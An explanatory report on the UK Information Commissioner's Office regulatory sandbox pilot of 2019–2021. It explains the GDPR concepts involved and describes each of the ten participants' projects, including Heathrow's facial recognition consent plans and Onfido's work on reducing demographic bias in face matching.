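# The first cohort of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Regulatory Sandbox, 2019–2020

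## What was the ICO sandbox pilot, and who took part?

The Regulatory Sandbox is a free service through which the UK's data protection regulator advises selected organisations that are developing new uses of personal data. The regulator, then named the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), piloted the service with ten organisations between 2019 and 2021 in what it called the beta phase. The ten included an airport, a drug company, a government ministry and a start-up that looks for financial crime in bank transfers. Some were working with machine learning, and others wanted to link public databases or record patients' consent in one place.

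The ICO oversaw data protection and freedom of information law, and it could audit organisations, take enforcement action against them and in some cases prosecute. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. The regulator's role and powers have not changed, but a board now collectively holds the legal powers that had all belonged to one person, the Commissioner. The sandbox continued after the pilot, and the ICO's *Latest news* page records a new participant as late as February 2026.

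### Origins

The ICO borrowed the idea of a sandbox from financial regulation. In its September 2018 call for views, the ICO (2018) named as a key point of reference the sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. The ICO had already promised a sandbox in its technology strategy for 2018–2021, and now wanted to know whether the plan was feasible and whether anyone would use it. It said from the start that participants would not be exempt from data protection law.

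Nearly 70 companies, trade associations, public authorities and others replied, according to Wiggin's *Information Commissioner's Office publishes analysis of initial responses to its regulatory sandbox*. They most wanted advice. IAPP's *New ICO project aims to facilitate privacy and innovation* lists requests including step-by-step walkthroughs of a planned use of data and early workshops with development teams. The ICO built the service around these requests, so the sandbox offered close consultation with the regulator but did not relax the rules.

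A discussion paper followed on 30 January 2019 and a workshop in London on 6 February. At that point the ICO (2019) aimed to open applications at the end of April. It opened them a month early, on 29 March, and closed them at noon on 24 May.

### Getting in

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) lists three criteria that applicants had to meet. The product or service had to be innovative in its use of personal data, bring a demonstrable public benefit, and operate in a "genuinely challenging or 'grey area' of data protection law". When it opened applications, the ICO had described the third criterion only as something it expected of many applicants. It had also said it would measure public benefit by breadth (how many people gain) and depth (how much each of them gains).

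The ICO deliberately kept the subject matter broad. Inside Privacy (2019), a law-firm blog, listed seven areas of interest from the ICO's guide for applicants. One included machine learning and automated decisions. The others covered topics such as biometrics, complex data sharing, new purposes for old data, and security.

The ICO chose ten participants from 64 applications. Staff scored each application against the criteria and drew up a shortlist, and an internal panel made the final choice. The ICO accepted at least two of the ten, FutureFlow and Onfido, on 1 July 2019 and announced all ten on 29 July.

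### What happened inside

Each participant signed terms and conditions, and the ICO assigned it a senior case officer as its main contact. The two sides then held a scoping visit to discuss the product and the legal problems it raised. The visit led to a sandbox plan, which listed objectives and the tasks needed to reach them. An internal ICO group had to approve the plan.

According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) on FutureFlow, the ICO visited the company on 30 July 2019, the company agreed the plan on 20 August, and the internal group approved it on 9 September. Work on the projects therefore began in earnest that September. Ian Hulme, then the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, dates the launch of the beta phase to the same month in *Combining privacy and innovation* (2020).

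Over the following months, ICO staff held workshops for each project, read draft documents and gave steers, which are informal advice on how the law probably applies. The ICO worded most of its conclusions tentatively. It told FutureFlow, for instance, that it "would likely be considered a Processor" (a term explained below). Participants did not have to follow a steer, but a participant that ignored one might have had to leave.

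When a project ended, the ICO published an exit report on it. A participant could also ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort", in which the ICO said that nothing it had seen in the sandbox indicated a breach of the law. This gave much less assurance than a certificate, since the ICO judged only what the participant had chosen to show it.

The exit reports are the main evidence on the individual projects, but they may understate failures. Under the ICO's terms for the next round, it drafted each report with the participant's input. If it did the same in the pilot, the two parties agreed on what each report said, and neither had much reason to dwell on failure.

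### Comfort from enforcement

The ICO also offered participants what it called "comfort from enforcement", a promise not to take immediate action if they accidentally broke data protection law while developing their products in the sandbox.

The ICO (2020) set out the detailed conditions in its entry letter to the Gambling Commission, a participant in the next round. The organisation had to report the breach at once, stop the use of data that caused it, and deal with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily. If it did all this, the ICO "would not expect" to take formal action. The organisation also had to maintain a productive dialogue with the ICO and follow the terms and conditions throughout.

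Participants still had to meet all their legal duties. In its letter, the ICO told the Gambling Commission that it must "continue to comply with such law in full". The ICO's promise did not bind the courts or other regulators, or affect customers' own rights. The ICO could also still act on problems revealed through the sandbox, particularly any that a participant had not fully disclosed.

The comfort probably offered little legal protection. The same letter explains that under its general policy the ICO would always talk to an organisation and establish the facts before deciding on enforcement. The sandbox added a stated expectation of leniency for those who owned up quickly, which may still have mattered to a company deciding whether to show its regulator an unfinished product.

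### The legal terms

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that applied in the UK from 25 May 2018. After the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, the UK kept it, with technical amendments, as the UK GDPR. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it and has separate rules for law enforcement.

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a private dental practice pays a software company to predict which patients will miss their appointments.

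The practice is the controller because it decides why and how to use the patients' data. The software company is a processor because it acts on the practice's instructions. If two practices set up the scheme and make those decisions together, they are joint controllers. If the software company starts using the same records for its own purpose, such as improving the product it sells to everyone else, it becomes a controller for that use. The same company can therefore be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another. Several participants in the pilot found these roles hard to work out, especially where many partners handled the same data.

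Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent. The practice might prefer to rely on legitimate interests. It must then identify a legitimate aim, show that using the data is necessary to achieve it, and weigh that aim against the patients' interests and rights. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and normally use the public task basis instead.

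Dental records contain health information, which makes them special category data, the legal term for sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin, or biometrics used to identify someone. The practice needs a condition under Article 9 of the GDPR to use them, as well as its lawful basis. One condition covers health care, but it generally applies only if a health professional is responsible for the use of the data.

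A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment of the risks that a use of data poses to people, and of how to reduce them. A controller must carry one out before any use of data likely to put people at high risk. The practice might write that the software could wrongly mark some patients as unreliable, giving them worse appointment times. Losing the fee when a patient stays away is a risk to the business, not to patients. The ICO found that participants tended to confuse the two kinds of risk.

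Finally, suppose the practice replaces each patient's name with a code before it sends the records. The data is now pseudonymised, but the GDPR still applies to it because the practice can turn the codes back into names, and an outsider might be able to identify patients by matching appointment times with another dataset. The GDPR would not apply to a count of missed appointments in a year, which would be anonymous because nobody could identify a patient from it. The ICO had to correct some participants who believed that they had made their data anonymous by encrypting it or hashing it (running it through a function that turns each name into a fixed string of characters).

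### The ten participants

The table below sorts the projects by the role of machine learning. "Central" means the product, as the participant first proposed it, could not work without a trained model. "Incidental" means the data analysis might well involve machine learning, but the legal questions would have been much the same without it. "Absent" means the ICO described no machine learning. The ICO lists five exits in 2020, and its page for 2021 adds four more.

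| Participant | Sector | Project | Machine learning | Listed exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow Airport | Aviation | Facial recognition at bag drops and boarding gates | Central | July 2020 |
| Jisc | Education | Code of practice for using student data to support wellbeing | Incidental (borderline) | July 2020 |
| FutureFlow | Finance | Tracing financial crime across several banks' data | Incidental (borderline) | November 2020 |
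| Onfido | Digital identity | Reducing bias in matching selfies to identity documents | Central | November 2020 |
| NHS Digital | Health | Central system for patients' consent to research uses of their data | Absent | December 2020 |
| Greater London Authority | Local government | Linking health, social and crime data to reduce violence | Absent | February 2021 |
| Novartis | Health | Voice technology for patient care | Central at the start | February 2021 |
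| Tonic Analytics | Roads and policing | Data analysis for road safety and crime prevention | Incidental (borderline) | February 2021 |
| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) | Central government | Matching records on private renting in Blackpool | Absent | March 2021 |
| TrustElevate | Children's online safety | Age checks and verified parental consent | Absent | None listed |

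Three of these labels are debatable. Jisc, a not-for-profit body that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, built no model. It wrote rules for institutions that wanted to analyse data about their students, some of which might use machine learning. The ICO wrote of FutureFlow's "analytics algorithms", which map the links between bank accounts and may or may not learn from data. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2021) on Tonic Analytics mentions artificial intelligence in brackets, as one part of the company's technology. Most of the advice in that case concerned which body was the controller, how long it could keep the data and how police forces could share it.

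Machine learning was central to three of the ten projects, or relevant to six on the broadest count. Only Onfido's project was about the behaviour of the model itself. Novartis's label refers to the start of its project because it eventually offered its product without the voice function.

### A year that became eighteen months

The ICO had planned for participants to spend no more than 12 months in the sandbox and to leave by September 2020. About halfway through the pilot, the COVID-19 pandemic delayed both the ICO and the participants. According to the ICO, nine of the ten participants left between June 2020 and March 2021.

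The listed exits can fall months after the work stopped, so those dates overstate some of the delays. According to the ICO's *Heathrow Airport Ltd Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*, the airport and the regulator agreed to end the project on 11 March 2020, four months before the listed date. FutureFlow finished on 21 August 2020, and Onfido's work ended the same month, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) on the company. Jisc's report is dated June 2020, although the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) on Jisc notes that one task was left incomplete because of the pandemic. All four finished within a year of September 2019, when the ICO approved their plans.

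The other five left the sandbox between December 2020 and March 2021, and the pandemic changed the work as well as the timetable for some of them. In June 2020, NHS Digital shifted its project towards recruiting volunteers for COVID-19 vaccine trials. Tonic Analytics had planned to run pilots with live personal data, but its partners in the police and the highways agency could not take part in time, so it did research with pseudonymised or non-personal data instead.

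## What did Heathrow and Onfido learn about using facial recognition lawfully?

Heathrow and Onfido worked with software that compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Heathrow wanted to use it on passengers in its terminals, and much of its sandbox project was about how to get their consent. Onfido already ran such checks for banks and other businesses, and wanted to find out whether its software made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. To test this, it needed to reuse photographs that its clients' customers had sent in.

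### Heathrow's plan

Heathrow (2018) announced a £50 million facial recognition project several months before it joined the sandbox. The airport already had automated bag drops, but airline staff still checked each passenger's identity before letting them use one. According to the ICO, queues often formed and the machines were underused.

Under the new plan, a passenger could consent at the bag drop itself and have a photograph taken there. Software would turn the photograph into a template, a numerical description of the face, and compare it with a template of the picture on the passport's chip. If the two matched, the passenger could drop off a bag without seeing an airline agent. A camera at the boarding gate would later take another photograph and compare it with the one from the bag drop, so the passenger would not have to show the passport again.

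Heathrow needed an Article 9 condition as well as a lawful basis because it would use the templates to identify people. It also had to know whether it or the airlines were responsible for the data.

In February 2020, the ICO told Heathrow that it was probably a joint controller with each airline, even though the legal duty to verify passengers' identities falls on the airlines. The airport and the airlines were deciding together to introduce the technology, but Heathrow was choosing how the checks would work and which legal grounds to rely on. Heathrow also had its own business interest, since it would get more use out of its equipment. The ICO advised the parties to set out their roles in a contract or in the airport's conditions of use. It also suggested that airports and airlines agree common standards, perhaps as a formal code of conduct under the GDPR.

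The ICO took a different view of an optional extra for flights to the United States. The bag-drop photograph would go to US Customs and Border Protection, which would compare it with pictures of people who had entered the US before. Heathrow would probably be a processor here, since it would only be providing the airlines with a service. The ICO thought the airlines could reasonably argue for legitimate interests as their lawful basis, and that explicit consent could cover the transfer abroad if passengers could still opt out while in the UK. It did not decide whether sending an ordinary digital photograph for this purpose counts as using biometric data.

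### Why Heathrow needed consent

Heathrow had hoped an existing law might let it scan passengers without asking them. A 2009 amendment to the Immigration Act 1971 required the airport to use biometrics in departure lounges that domestic and international passengers share. Without a check, an international passenger in transit could swap boarding passes with a domestic passenger, take the domestic flight and avoid border control. Head for Points (2022), a travel website, dates the use of face scans on domestic flights to 2017.

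Heathrow asked whether this duty could justify scanning everyone, since complying with a legal obligation is one of the lawful bases in Article 6. In November 2019 the ICO said it could not. The amendment dealt with one security problem in one kind of lounge, and the new system went well beyond that. Heathrow and the ICO agreed that a wider law might eventually provide a lawful basis, but the airport and the airlines would still need an Article 9 condition. The ICO suggested that Heathrow rely on consent as its lawful basis and explicit consent as its condition.

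### The boarding-pass scan

Heathrow had planned to show each passenger a full consent statement on a screen and have them press "yes", but it worried that this would take too long. At a workshop in December 2019, the two sides discussed a quicker method, in which passengers would join a clearly signed queue for facial recognition. A screen would tell them that scanning their boarding pass there counted as explicit consent, and they would not have to accept a separate statement.

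The ICO recognised that this might conflict with its own guidance. It still let Heathrow draw up a test plan, and was open to updating the guidance if the method proved effective. Heathrow sent an outline on 29 January 2020, and the ICO replied on 7 February that the method was "still largely inadequate" and would not meet the GDPR's standard for consent, particularly because the consent had to be explicit.

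The ICO did not publish detailed reasons, but the difficulty is fairly clear. A person can give ordinary consent through any clear action that shows agreement, whereas explicit consent needs an express statement. Passengers routinely scan boarding passes at airports, so a record of the scan would not show whether someone had read the sign and agreed or had missed it. Pressing "yes" below a consent statement at least connects the action to the statement.

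On 10 March Heathrow postponed further work on the boarding-pass method and went back to on-screen statements, which the ICO considered acceptable in principle. Heathrow still had to write statements that met the legal standard and explain the system properly before asking anyone to agree to it.

The sandbox plan also included a live test in which passengers would try the consent process and say what they had understood, but Heathrow left the sandbox before the test took place. The ICO therefore judged the boarding-pass method from a written outline, and it acknowledged in a footnote that it could not rule on alternatives to consent statements without testing. Without the test, nobody found out how many passengers would have noticed the sign, or how many would have read the statement before pressing "yes".

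Slaughter and May concluded in *ICO signals an extended runway for Heathrow's facial recognition plans* that organisations need clear consent procedures even if these make a service slower or harder to automate. This was a drawback for Heathrow because the project was mainly meant to save time.

### Facial recognition at Heathrow since 2020

The airport-wide system still appears to be mostly a plan. Steer's *H8 capital expenditure assessment* (2026), a consultancy report for the Civil Aviation Authority, lists an £8 million passenger biometrics project in Heathrow's plans for 2027–2031, with no spending before then. It also lists a £160 million passenger automation programme that includes biometric identity checks. As of July 2025, that programme had not passed Heathrow's first internal approval stage.

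British Airways has tried something similar at Heathrow's Terminal 5. In November 2022, Head for Points reported that the airline was inviting selected passengers by email to scan their face, passport and boarding pass on a smartphone before travelling. Cameras at the airport then recognised them. Amadeus, which supplied the technology, described a six-month trial that began with some flights to Malaga and covered both bag drop and boarding. Passengers chose whether to enrol, and because enrolling was separate from the usual airport steps, their agreement is much easier to demonstrate than if they had only scanned a boarding pass.

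Heathrow also uses facial recognition for security. Its *Security privacy notice* (2026) lists biometric cameras and face-recognition systems, and gives the legal grounds as legitimate interests, substantial public interest and legal obligations instead of consent. The ICO's sandbox advice was about a service meant to speed up departures, so it does not settle whether those grounds are sound for security checks.

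Heathrow is among the airports due to get border-control gates that recognise returning British travellers by their faces, according to Lawrence (2026) in *UK airports are swapping passports for contactless ‘face scanners’*. These gates are separate from the sandbox project. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK’s new contactless e-gates* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for passport-free gates.

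### Onfido as processor and controller

In a typical Onfido check, someone opening a bank account online submits a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. Onfido estimates whether the document is genuine and whether the faces match, with help from human analysts where necessary, and sends the bank a report. The bank makes the final decision, but the ICO thought a client was highly likely to give a failed check significant weight and turn the person away. Errors in the software could therefore prevent people from accessing services.

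Onfido trained its face matcher on images from these checks, if the client had agreed. The ICO observed that AI suppliers and their clients usually treat the supplier as a processor. It thought this was probably right when Onfido checked someone's identity for a bank. But it thought Onfido was probably a controller when Onfido pooled images from many clients and decided for itself how to train its models on them, even though the clients would benefit from better software.

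As a controller, Onfido needed its own lawful basis, and the ICO suggested legitimate interests. Onfido weighed its interests against those of the people in the pictures as part of a DPIA. One risk was that someone could steal images that Onfido would otherwise not have kept. Another was that people might later be checked by an algorithm that their own pictures had helped to train. Onfido stored the research images in a separate secure system and kept them no longer than the client had specified for its own purposes.

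### Why the labels were more sensitive than the faces

Onfido's clients needed an Article 9 condition for identity checks because the purpose of using face data in those checks was to identify someone. During training, Onfido used the data only to improve its software. The ICO therefore thought the data was probably not special category data at that stage, even though Onfido might have been able to identify people from it.

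To look for bias, Onfido also had to sort the faces into groups. It grouped them by the country that had issued each identity document, so a person with a French document was labelled "French/European". The ICO thought these labels probably revealed racial or ethnic origin, which is special category data whatever the purpose. Its view covered labels from which someone could infer ethnic origin. An identity document shows nationality, and French citizens have many ethnic origins, but Onfido was using the country as a rough guide to how faces differ.

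Oddly, Onfido could train a biased model without an Article 9 condition but needed one to measure the bias. The ICO pointed to the substantial public interest condition, specifically the equality of opportunity provision in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018. This provision allows an organisation to use certain sensitive data to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining equality.

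The provision suits bias research because a researcher can compare error rates between groups without making decisions about particular people. An organisation cannot rely on it to make such decisions, to do work likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or to use the data of anyone who has objected. Onfido had to keep a short policy document on its compliance measures and how long it would hold the data. It planned to use finer groupings in future, and the ICO said Onfido would have to keep reconsidering what the new labels revealed.

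### Informing people who never deal with Onfido

The right to object is of little use to people who do not know that Onfido has their picture. Many clients collected the images themselves and passed them on. Others used Onfido's image-capture screen, but often customised it to show only the client's brand. In most cases, Onfido also had no email address for the person.

Onfido dealt with this mainly through its clients. Its contracts required them to tell customers how Onfido would use their data, and its technical documentation included reminders. It also published a privacy notice on its website, and was considering checks on whether new clients were likely to meet their privacy obligations. If someone asked Onfido to delete their data or stop using it, Onfido identified the client and put the two in touch.

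The ICO was satisfied that Onfido was making a substantial effort and identified nothing more that Onfido had to do. However, it said it was still developing its thinking on privacy notices in complex AI supply chains. The problem remained unsettled because a person's only realistic chance of learning about Onfido's research was to read another company's notice.

### Onfido's experiment

In February 2020, during the sandbox project, Onfido's research team published *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020). The study used 6.8 million pairs of images from Onfido's checks, each consisting of a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. European documents appeared in 61% of the pairs, Asian documents in 4.7% and African documents in 0.5%.

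The model converts each image into a list of numbers, which work like the coordinates of a point. If the points for two images are closer than a set threshold, the model accepts them as the same person. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts, and a high rate makes it easier for a fraudster to pass as someone else. The false rejection rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, which shuts out honest customers. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The team therefore compared models at thresholds that gave the same overall false acceptance rate, 1 in 100,000.

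The team started with a model trained on a large public collection of face images. It did badly on identity documents, where holograms and printed patterns often cover part of the face, and it rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on Onfido's own images, using three at a time, such as a selfie, the same person's document and a stranger's document. The training pushed the model to place the genuine pair closer together than the false pair by a set margin. After this training, false rejections fell to 0.6%.

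Fine-tuning also widened the differences between groups. When the team compared selfies with documents belonging to other people, and both people were from Africa, the false acceptance rate was about 100 times the overall rate, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Within Europe and within America, it was about 1.5 times the overall rate. The training data contained few African faces, and the model represented them as similar to one another, which made false matches more likely.

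Bruveris and colleagues changed how often the training drew on images from each group, rather than collecting a more balanced dataset. One method drew on every continent equally often, and another gave Africa and Asia three times the weight of the others. The researchers accepted that critics could call these weights arbitrary, so they also tried dynamic sampling, in which the weights change during training.

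In dynamic sampling, the team paused at intervals to measure each group's false acceptance rate (FAR) and set its new weight as:

weight = FAR^(log₁₀ 4)

The exponent is about 0.6, so a group with ten times the error rate of another gets about four times the weight, and a group with a hundred times the error rate gets about sixteen times. As the model improves on one group, that group's weight falls and training shifts towards whichever group now has the highest error rate. To keep the weights from changing sharply, each update combined one fifth of the new weight with four fifths of the old one.

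All three methods reduced the differences between continents by similar amounts. The gap in false acceptance rates between Africa and Europe fell from 63-fold to 2.5-fold. A fourth approach, which trained on large batches from one continent at a time, failed because the model repeatedly got better on African faces and worse on Asian ones, then the reverse.

Averages for whole continents still hid large differences between countries. After dynamic sampling, the false acceptance rate was about 1 in 13,000 for Asia but 1 in 2,000 within China. Setting the weights by country improved the results for most countries. At the country level, fixed weights did better than dynamic ones, possibly because the team had too few images from some countries and the model learned those images too closely.

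These gains came with a slight rise in false rejections. Before the team rebalanced the training, women's false acceptance rate was about twice men's. Both rates fell afterwards, but the relative gap between them grew. The researchers suspected that the gap came from the training data, which had almost twice as many men as women where the sex was known. The sex was unknown for 36% of the pairs, and the team chose not to have software guess it, partly to limit its use of sensitive data, which made the bias a little harder to study.

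Bruveris and colleagues also warned that ethnicity might not explain all the differences between countries, because cameras and the security features on documents vary too. Data protection law prevented them from releasing the dataset, so the results are hard for outsiders to check. The ICO relied on Onfido's account and wrote only that the company had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly.

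Large differences persist in other face matchers. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) found that four strong open models wrongly matched African faces about seven to nine times as often as Caucasian ones at the same threshold, though a new matching method cut the ratio to between 0.9 and 1.7 without retraining the models. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of historical bias in an algorithm that police across the UK use to search stored images. The ICO's 2024 guidance on biometric recognition kept the purpose test it had applied to Onfido's training data. The American security company Entrust bought Onfido the same year.

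## What did the other eight projects do, and how did they end?

Most of the other eight projects needed one organisation to use records that another had collected. When FutureFlow and Tonic Analytics left, the ICO thought their systems, in the form it had seen, probably complied with the law. Jisc finished its code of practice. The pandemic redirected NHS Digital, led Novartis to drop its voice function and ended the ministry's housing pilot. The Greater London Authority left with work still to do. There is no exit report for TrustElevate.

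### FutureFlow

Money launderers can move funds through several banks so that no single bank sees the whole route. FutureFlow wanted to pool the banks' transaction records and map the links between accounts. It could start from accounts a bank already suspected, or pick out unusually complex networks for the banks' analysts to examine. To do either, it had to recognise the same account in different banks' records without learning who owned it.

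Suppose a customer of Bank A pays £500 to a customer of Bank B. Bank A records a debit and Bank B a credit, and both records contain both account numbers. The banks agree on a hash function, a secret key and a standard format for account numbers. Each bank then combines every account number with the key and runs the result through the function. The same input always gives the same output, so both banks turn the payer's number into, say, 7F3A and the recipient's into C91E (real hashes are much longer). Without the key, an outsider who knew the function could hash every possible account number and look for matches, because account numbers are short.

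The ICO described two ways of handling the data after that. In the indirect mode, the banks send it to a trusted third party, such as a large consultancy, which does not know the key. The third party finds duplicate records of the same payment, such as £500 from 7F3A to C91E, and deletes one. It can also replace 7F3A with a random identifier, such as 58, wherever it appears. Nobody can calculate the hash from 58, but FutureFlow can still see every payment that account 58 made. In the direct mode, FutureFlow receives the hashes and removes the duplicates itself.

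The ICO decided that the data was pseudonymised in both modes, because a "motivated intruder" who got hold of it might still identify people. It did not describe how, but the random identifiers hide account numbers and leave the amounts and times in place. Someone who knew about two or three of a neighbour's payments could search for them, find the account and read the rest of its history.

The ICO called re-identification "reasonably likely" in its summary but only "theoretically" possible in its detailed reasoning. This inconsistency matters because the GDPR's test depends on which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. A firmer reason for treating the data as personal, in line with the ICO's review of the pilot, is that the banks kept the key. The conclusion would change under the ICO's 2025 guidance on anonymisation only if the data counted as anonymous in FutureFlow's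 hands, even though FutureFlow works for the banks that hold the key.

The ICO thought the banks were probably controllers, with FutureFlow and any third party as their processors. It suggested legitimate interests as the banks' lawful basis. It doubted that the banks could use legal obligation as their basis for screening huge numbers of accounts before anyone suspected the holders of wrongdoing, though that basis might suit a later joint investigation of suspicious accounts.

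The ICO concluded that FutureFlow's platform probably handled data securely and without breaching the law. It also said banks should investigate FutureFlow's reports properly and not withdraw a customer's services based on a report alone. According to the ICO's review, this conclusion helped FutureFlow develop partnerships with other organisations.

### Jisc

Some universities were already considering whether the data they held could show which students might need help with their wellbeing. Jisc had a code of practice for using student data to improve learning, and it wanted a similar one for mental health and student support. The ICO mentioned delayed student-loan payments, family background and information from accommodation providers as possible data to use.

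Jisc produced a purpose matrix, a set of questions that a university answers about each source of data it wants to reuse. The answers help it decide whether the new use is compatible with the original one, and whether it must give students more information or ask their permission. Jisc and the ICO decided against a list of acceptable sources because universities hold different data and collected it for different reasons. One might have recorded family background for official statistics, and another to help students from groups that rarely go to university.

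Choosing a lawful basis was awkward because a British university is partly a public authority and partly a private institution. It can use the public task basis if its charter or another legal source gives it a relevant public task, such as a duty of care for students' wellbeing. Otherwise, it can consider legitimate interests. Each university has to check its own powers because the answer can differ between them.

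The analysis would also reveal or suggest things about students' mental health, so universities needed an Article 9 condition. The health care condition probably did not apply, because a medical professional would not usually be in charge. The ICO preferred a substantial public interest condition for safeguarding children and "individuals at risk". A university relying on it must show that its students need care or support, are at risk of harm and cannot protect themselves. It must also explain why it could not reasonably ask for consent.

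The ICO agreed in principle that students as a group could meet this description. That is a generous reading, since most students are adults who can look after themselves, and the analysis is meant to find the minority who may need help. However, the ICO left each university to prove and document its case.

Jisc also wrote a DPIA template that lists likely risks to students and ways to reduce them, and tried it informally with partners in another project. When it left, Jisc had not finished the evidence that the analysis was necessary. It had agreed to weigh the intrusion against the harm that the resulting help might prevent. A report it had commissioned in 2018 argued for making better use of data on student wellbeing, but the pandemic interrupted further work. A mental health professional on Jisc's staff had approved the code's recommendations, but Jisc was still looking for outside experts.

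This was a significant gap, because public task, legitimate interests and the safeguarding condition all require the use of data to be necessary. A university that adopted the code would have a good list of questions but would still need its own evidence that the analysis helped students.

### NHS Digital

NHS Digital, which then ran national data and technology services for the health system in England, wanted one place where patients could agree to share their health data for research. The project had barely begun when NHS Digital moved staff to the pandemic response in late February 2020. In June, NHS Digital and the ICO narrowed the project to a service where people could sign up to hear from researchers running COVID-19 vaccine trials. The service opened in July.

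Volunteers confirmed their email address, answered questions about their health and occupation, and gave NHS Digital permission to pass their details to researchers whose trials might suit them. The researchers had to get separate consent from volunteers to join a trial.

The government had directed NHS Digital to collect data for COVID-19 purposes, so NHS Digital and the ICO discussed whether legal obligation could be the lawful basis. The ICO advised against it because people could choose whether to sign up, even though NHS Digital had to run the service, and because relying on legal obligation would have taken away volunteers' right to object. They settled on public task. NHS Digital still needed volunteers' consent to share their answers because of the common law duty of confidence, but the requirements for that consent differ from those under the GDPR.

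The ICO also found gaps in the privacy notice. Someone who abandoned the sign-up form might still hear from vaccine researchers, because other laws allowed researchers to find potential volunteers through health records. NHS Digital added an explanation of this and a warning about scam emails. It had no time to build a proper identity check, so it did not link answers on the form to medical records.

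By the time of the exit report in December 2020, about 310,000 people had registered, against a target of 500,000 by the end of the year. The sandbox did not produce the general consent service, although NHS Digital expected to extend the vaccine system to other research.

### Novartis

Novartis was developing software that would let patients fill in health questionnaires at home, so doctors could follow their symptoms and decide whom to see first. The company originally wanted patients and clinicians to use it by voice.

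The ICO thought the NHS body using the software would be the controller, and the technology company running it for the NHS would be a processor. Novartis would probably be neither, because it would have no access to patient data once the product was in use. Novartis still drafted a DPIA and privacy information to save the NHS some work.

The ICO said that voice software uses biometric data if it analyses a patient's vocal characteristics, but not if it only turns their words into text, though the words may well be health data. The biometric data becomes special category data if the purpose is to identify the speaker. Novartis decided that it did not need to identify people by voice. The ICO also warned that a voice supplier would become a controller if it used recordings to train its own models, and that poor recognition of some dialects could give doctors wrong information.

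The two sides also discussed having the software cancel a follow-up appointment when a patient's answers showed a marked improvement. The ICO thought that this could count as a significant automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, and that the patient's own answers did not amount to human involvement. The software could instead suggest a cancellation, as long as a clinician looked at the data before deciding. The ICO recommended training because busy clinicians might start to accept the suggestions without checking them.

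During the pandemic, Novartis and its NHS clients prioritised monitoring patients remotely. The voice function was not ready for a launch in early 2021, so Novartis offered a version that patients and clinicians used by typing, and said it intended to return to voice later.

### The ministry's housing pilot in Blackpool

MHCLG wanted to combine its own records with those of Blackpool Council and the Department for Work and Pensions to find badly maintained rented homes. About 80% of households in Blackpool's central wards received state benefits. According to the ICO, landlords could treat these payments as a guaranteed income and had little reason to look after their properties. The council would use the combined data to pursue bad landlords, and jobcentre staff would use it to recommend safe housing.

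Public task looked like the right lawful basis, but it only works if the law gives each body the power to use the data this way. At a workshop in January 2020, the ministry and the ICO agreed that someone needed to check housing law for such a power. The Digital Economy Act 2017 was another possible source, since it lets public authorities share data to improve services if they meet certain conditions. They also removed data that the pilot did not need, and considered replacing some sensitive details with a simple flag. The ICO pointed out that the flag would still be special category data, since it could expose a household to discrimination.

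The ministry paused the pilot in March 2020. In October, the ICO gave it a checklist in place of steers, including legal powers, each partner's role and whether the new use of the data was compatible with the reason for collecting it. By March 2021 nobody intended to restart the pilot. The ministry's main lesson was to settle the legal powers, and get its partners to commit their data, before starting technical work.

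### The Greater London Authority's data on violence

The Greater London Authority (GLA) already ran SafeStats, a platform that holds emergency-service data from bodies such as Transport for London and the British Transport Police. Analysts in the Metropolitan Police and local community safety partnerships use it to plan their work. The GLA wanted to add public health data and more detailed local figures to study the causes of violence and intervene earlier.

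The records did not name people, but the ICO and the GLA agreed that someone could combine them with other data to identify individuals, so the GDPR applied. It did not require the GLA to identify everyone to send them privacy notices or answer their requests. Identifying them would have made the data more intrusive. The GLA instead had to publish a notice online and answer requests from people who supplied enough information for it to find their records. It chose public task as its lawful basis, citing the Mayor's powers to promote health and social development.

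The ICO said the project did not try to identify individuals or act against them, but it also described predictive tools that would help decide when and where to intervene, and with whom. It did not explain how the GLA and its partners could choose whom to help without identifying anyone, or whether the tools would learn from data.

The GLA commissioned research, completed in April 2020, which found that the public supported sharing health and school data to reduce violence, but not biometric or location data. People also wanted the GLA to pilot the sharing first. The pandemic prevented a planned on-site security assessment and delayed other work. The ICO praised the GLA's preparation and said it was well placed to develop its policies, but did not give the view on compliance that it gave FutureFlow.

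### Tonic Analytics

Tonic Analytics ran the Galileo Programme for the police and Highways England, which then ran England's motorways and major roads. The programme combined data on vehicles, driver behaviour, traffic and weather to look for patterns in crime and dangerous driving. One research pilot used several months of traffic and speed-camera data. Another combined the police's list of number plates of interest with other records to look for links between types of offence. The data included registration and vehicle identification numbers but no names or addresses.

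Tonic Analytics had expected to rely on the GDPR's exemption for research. During the project, it became clear that the separate rules for law enforcement applied instead. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep research data indefinitely if necessary, but the law enforcement rules do not, so Tonic Analytics set a limit of 12 months after receiving the data or 30 days after finishing the work, whichever came first. The police also could not use the research to investigate or prosecute a particular person.

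The partners chose Gloucestershire Constabulary as the controller, with Tonic Analytics as its processor. The ICO thought other police forces could probably send data straight to the company if they had suitable agreements and safeguards. It also found that the constabulary's existing privacy notice might not have given people enough information about the research, and the constabulary revised it.

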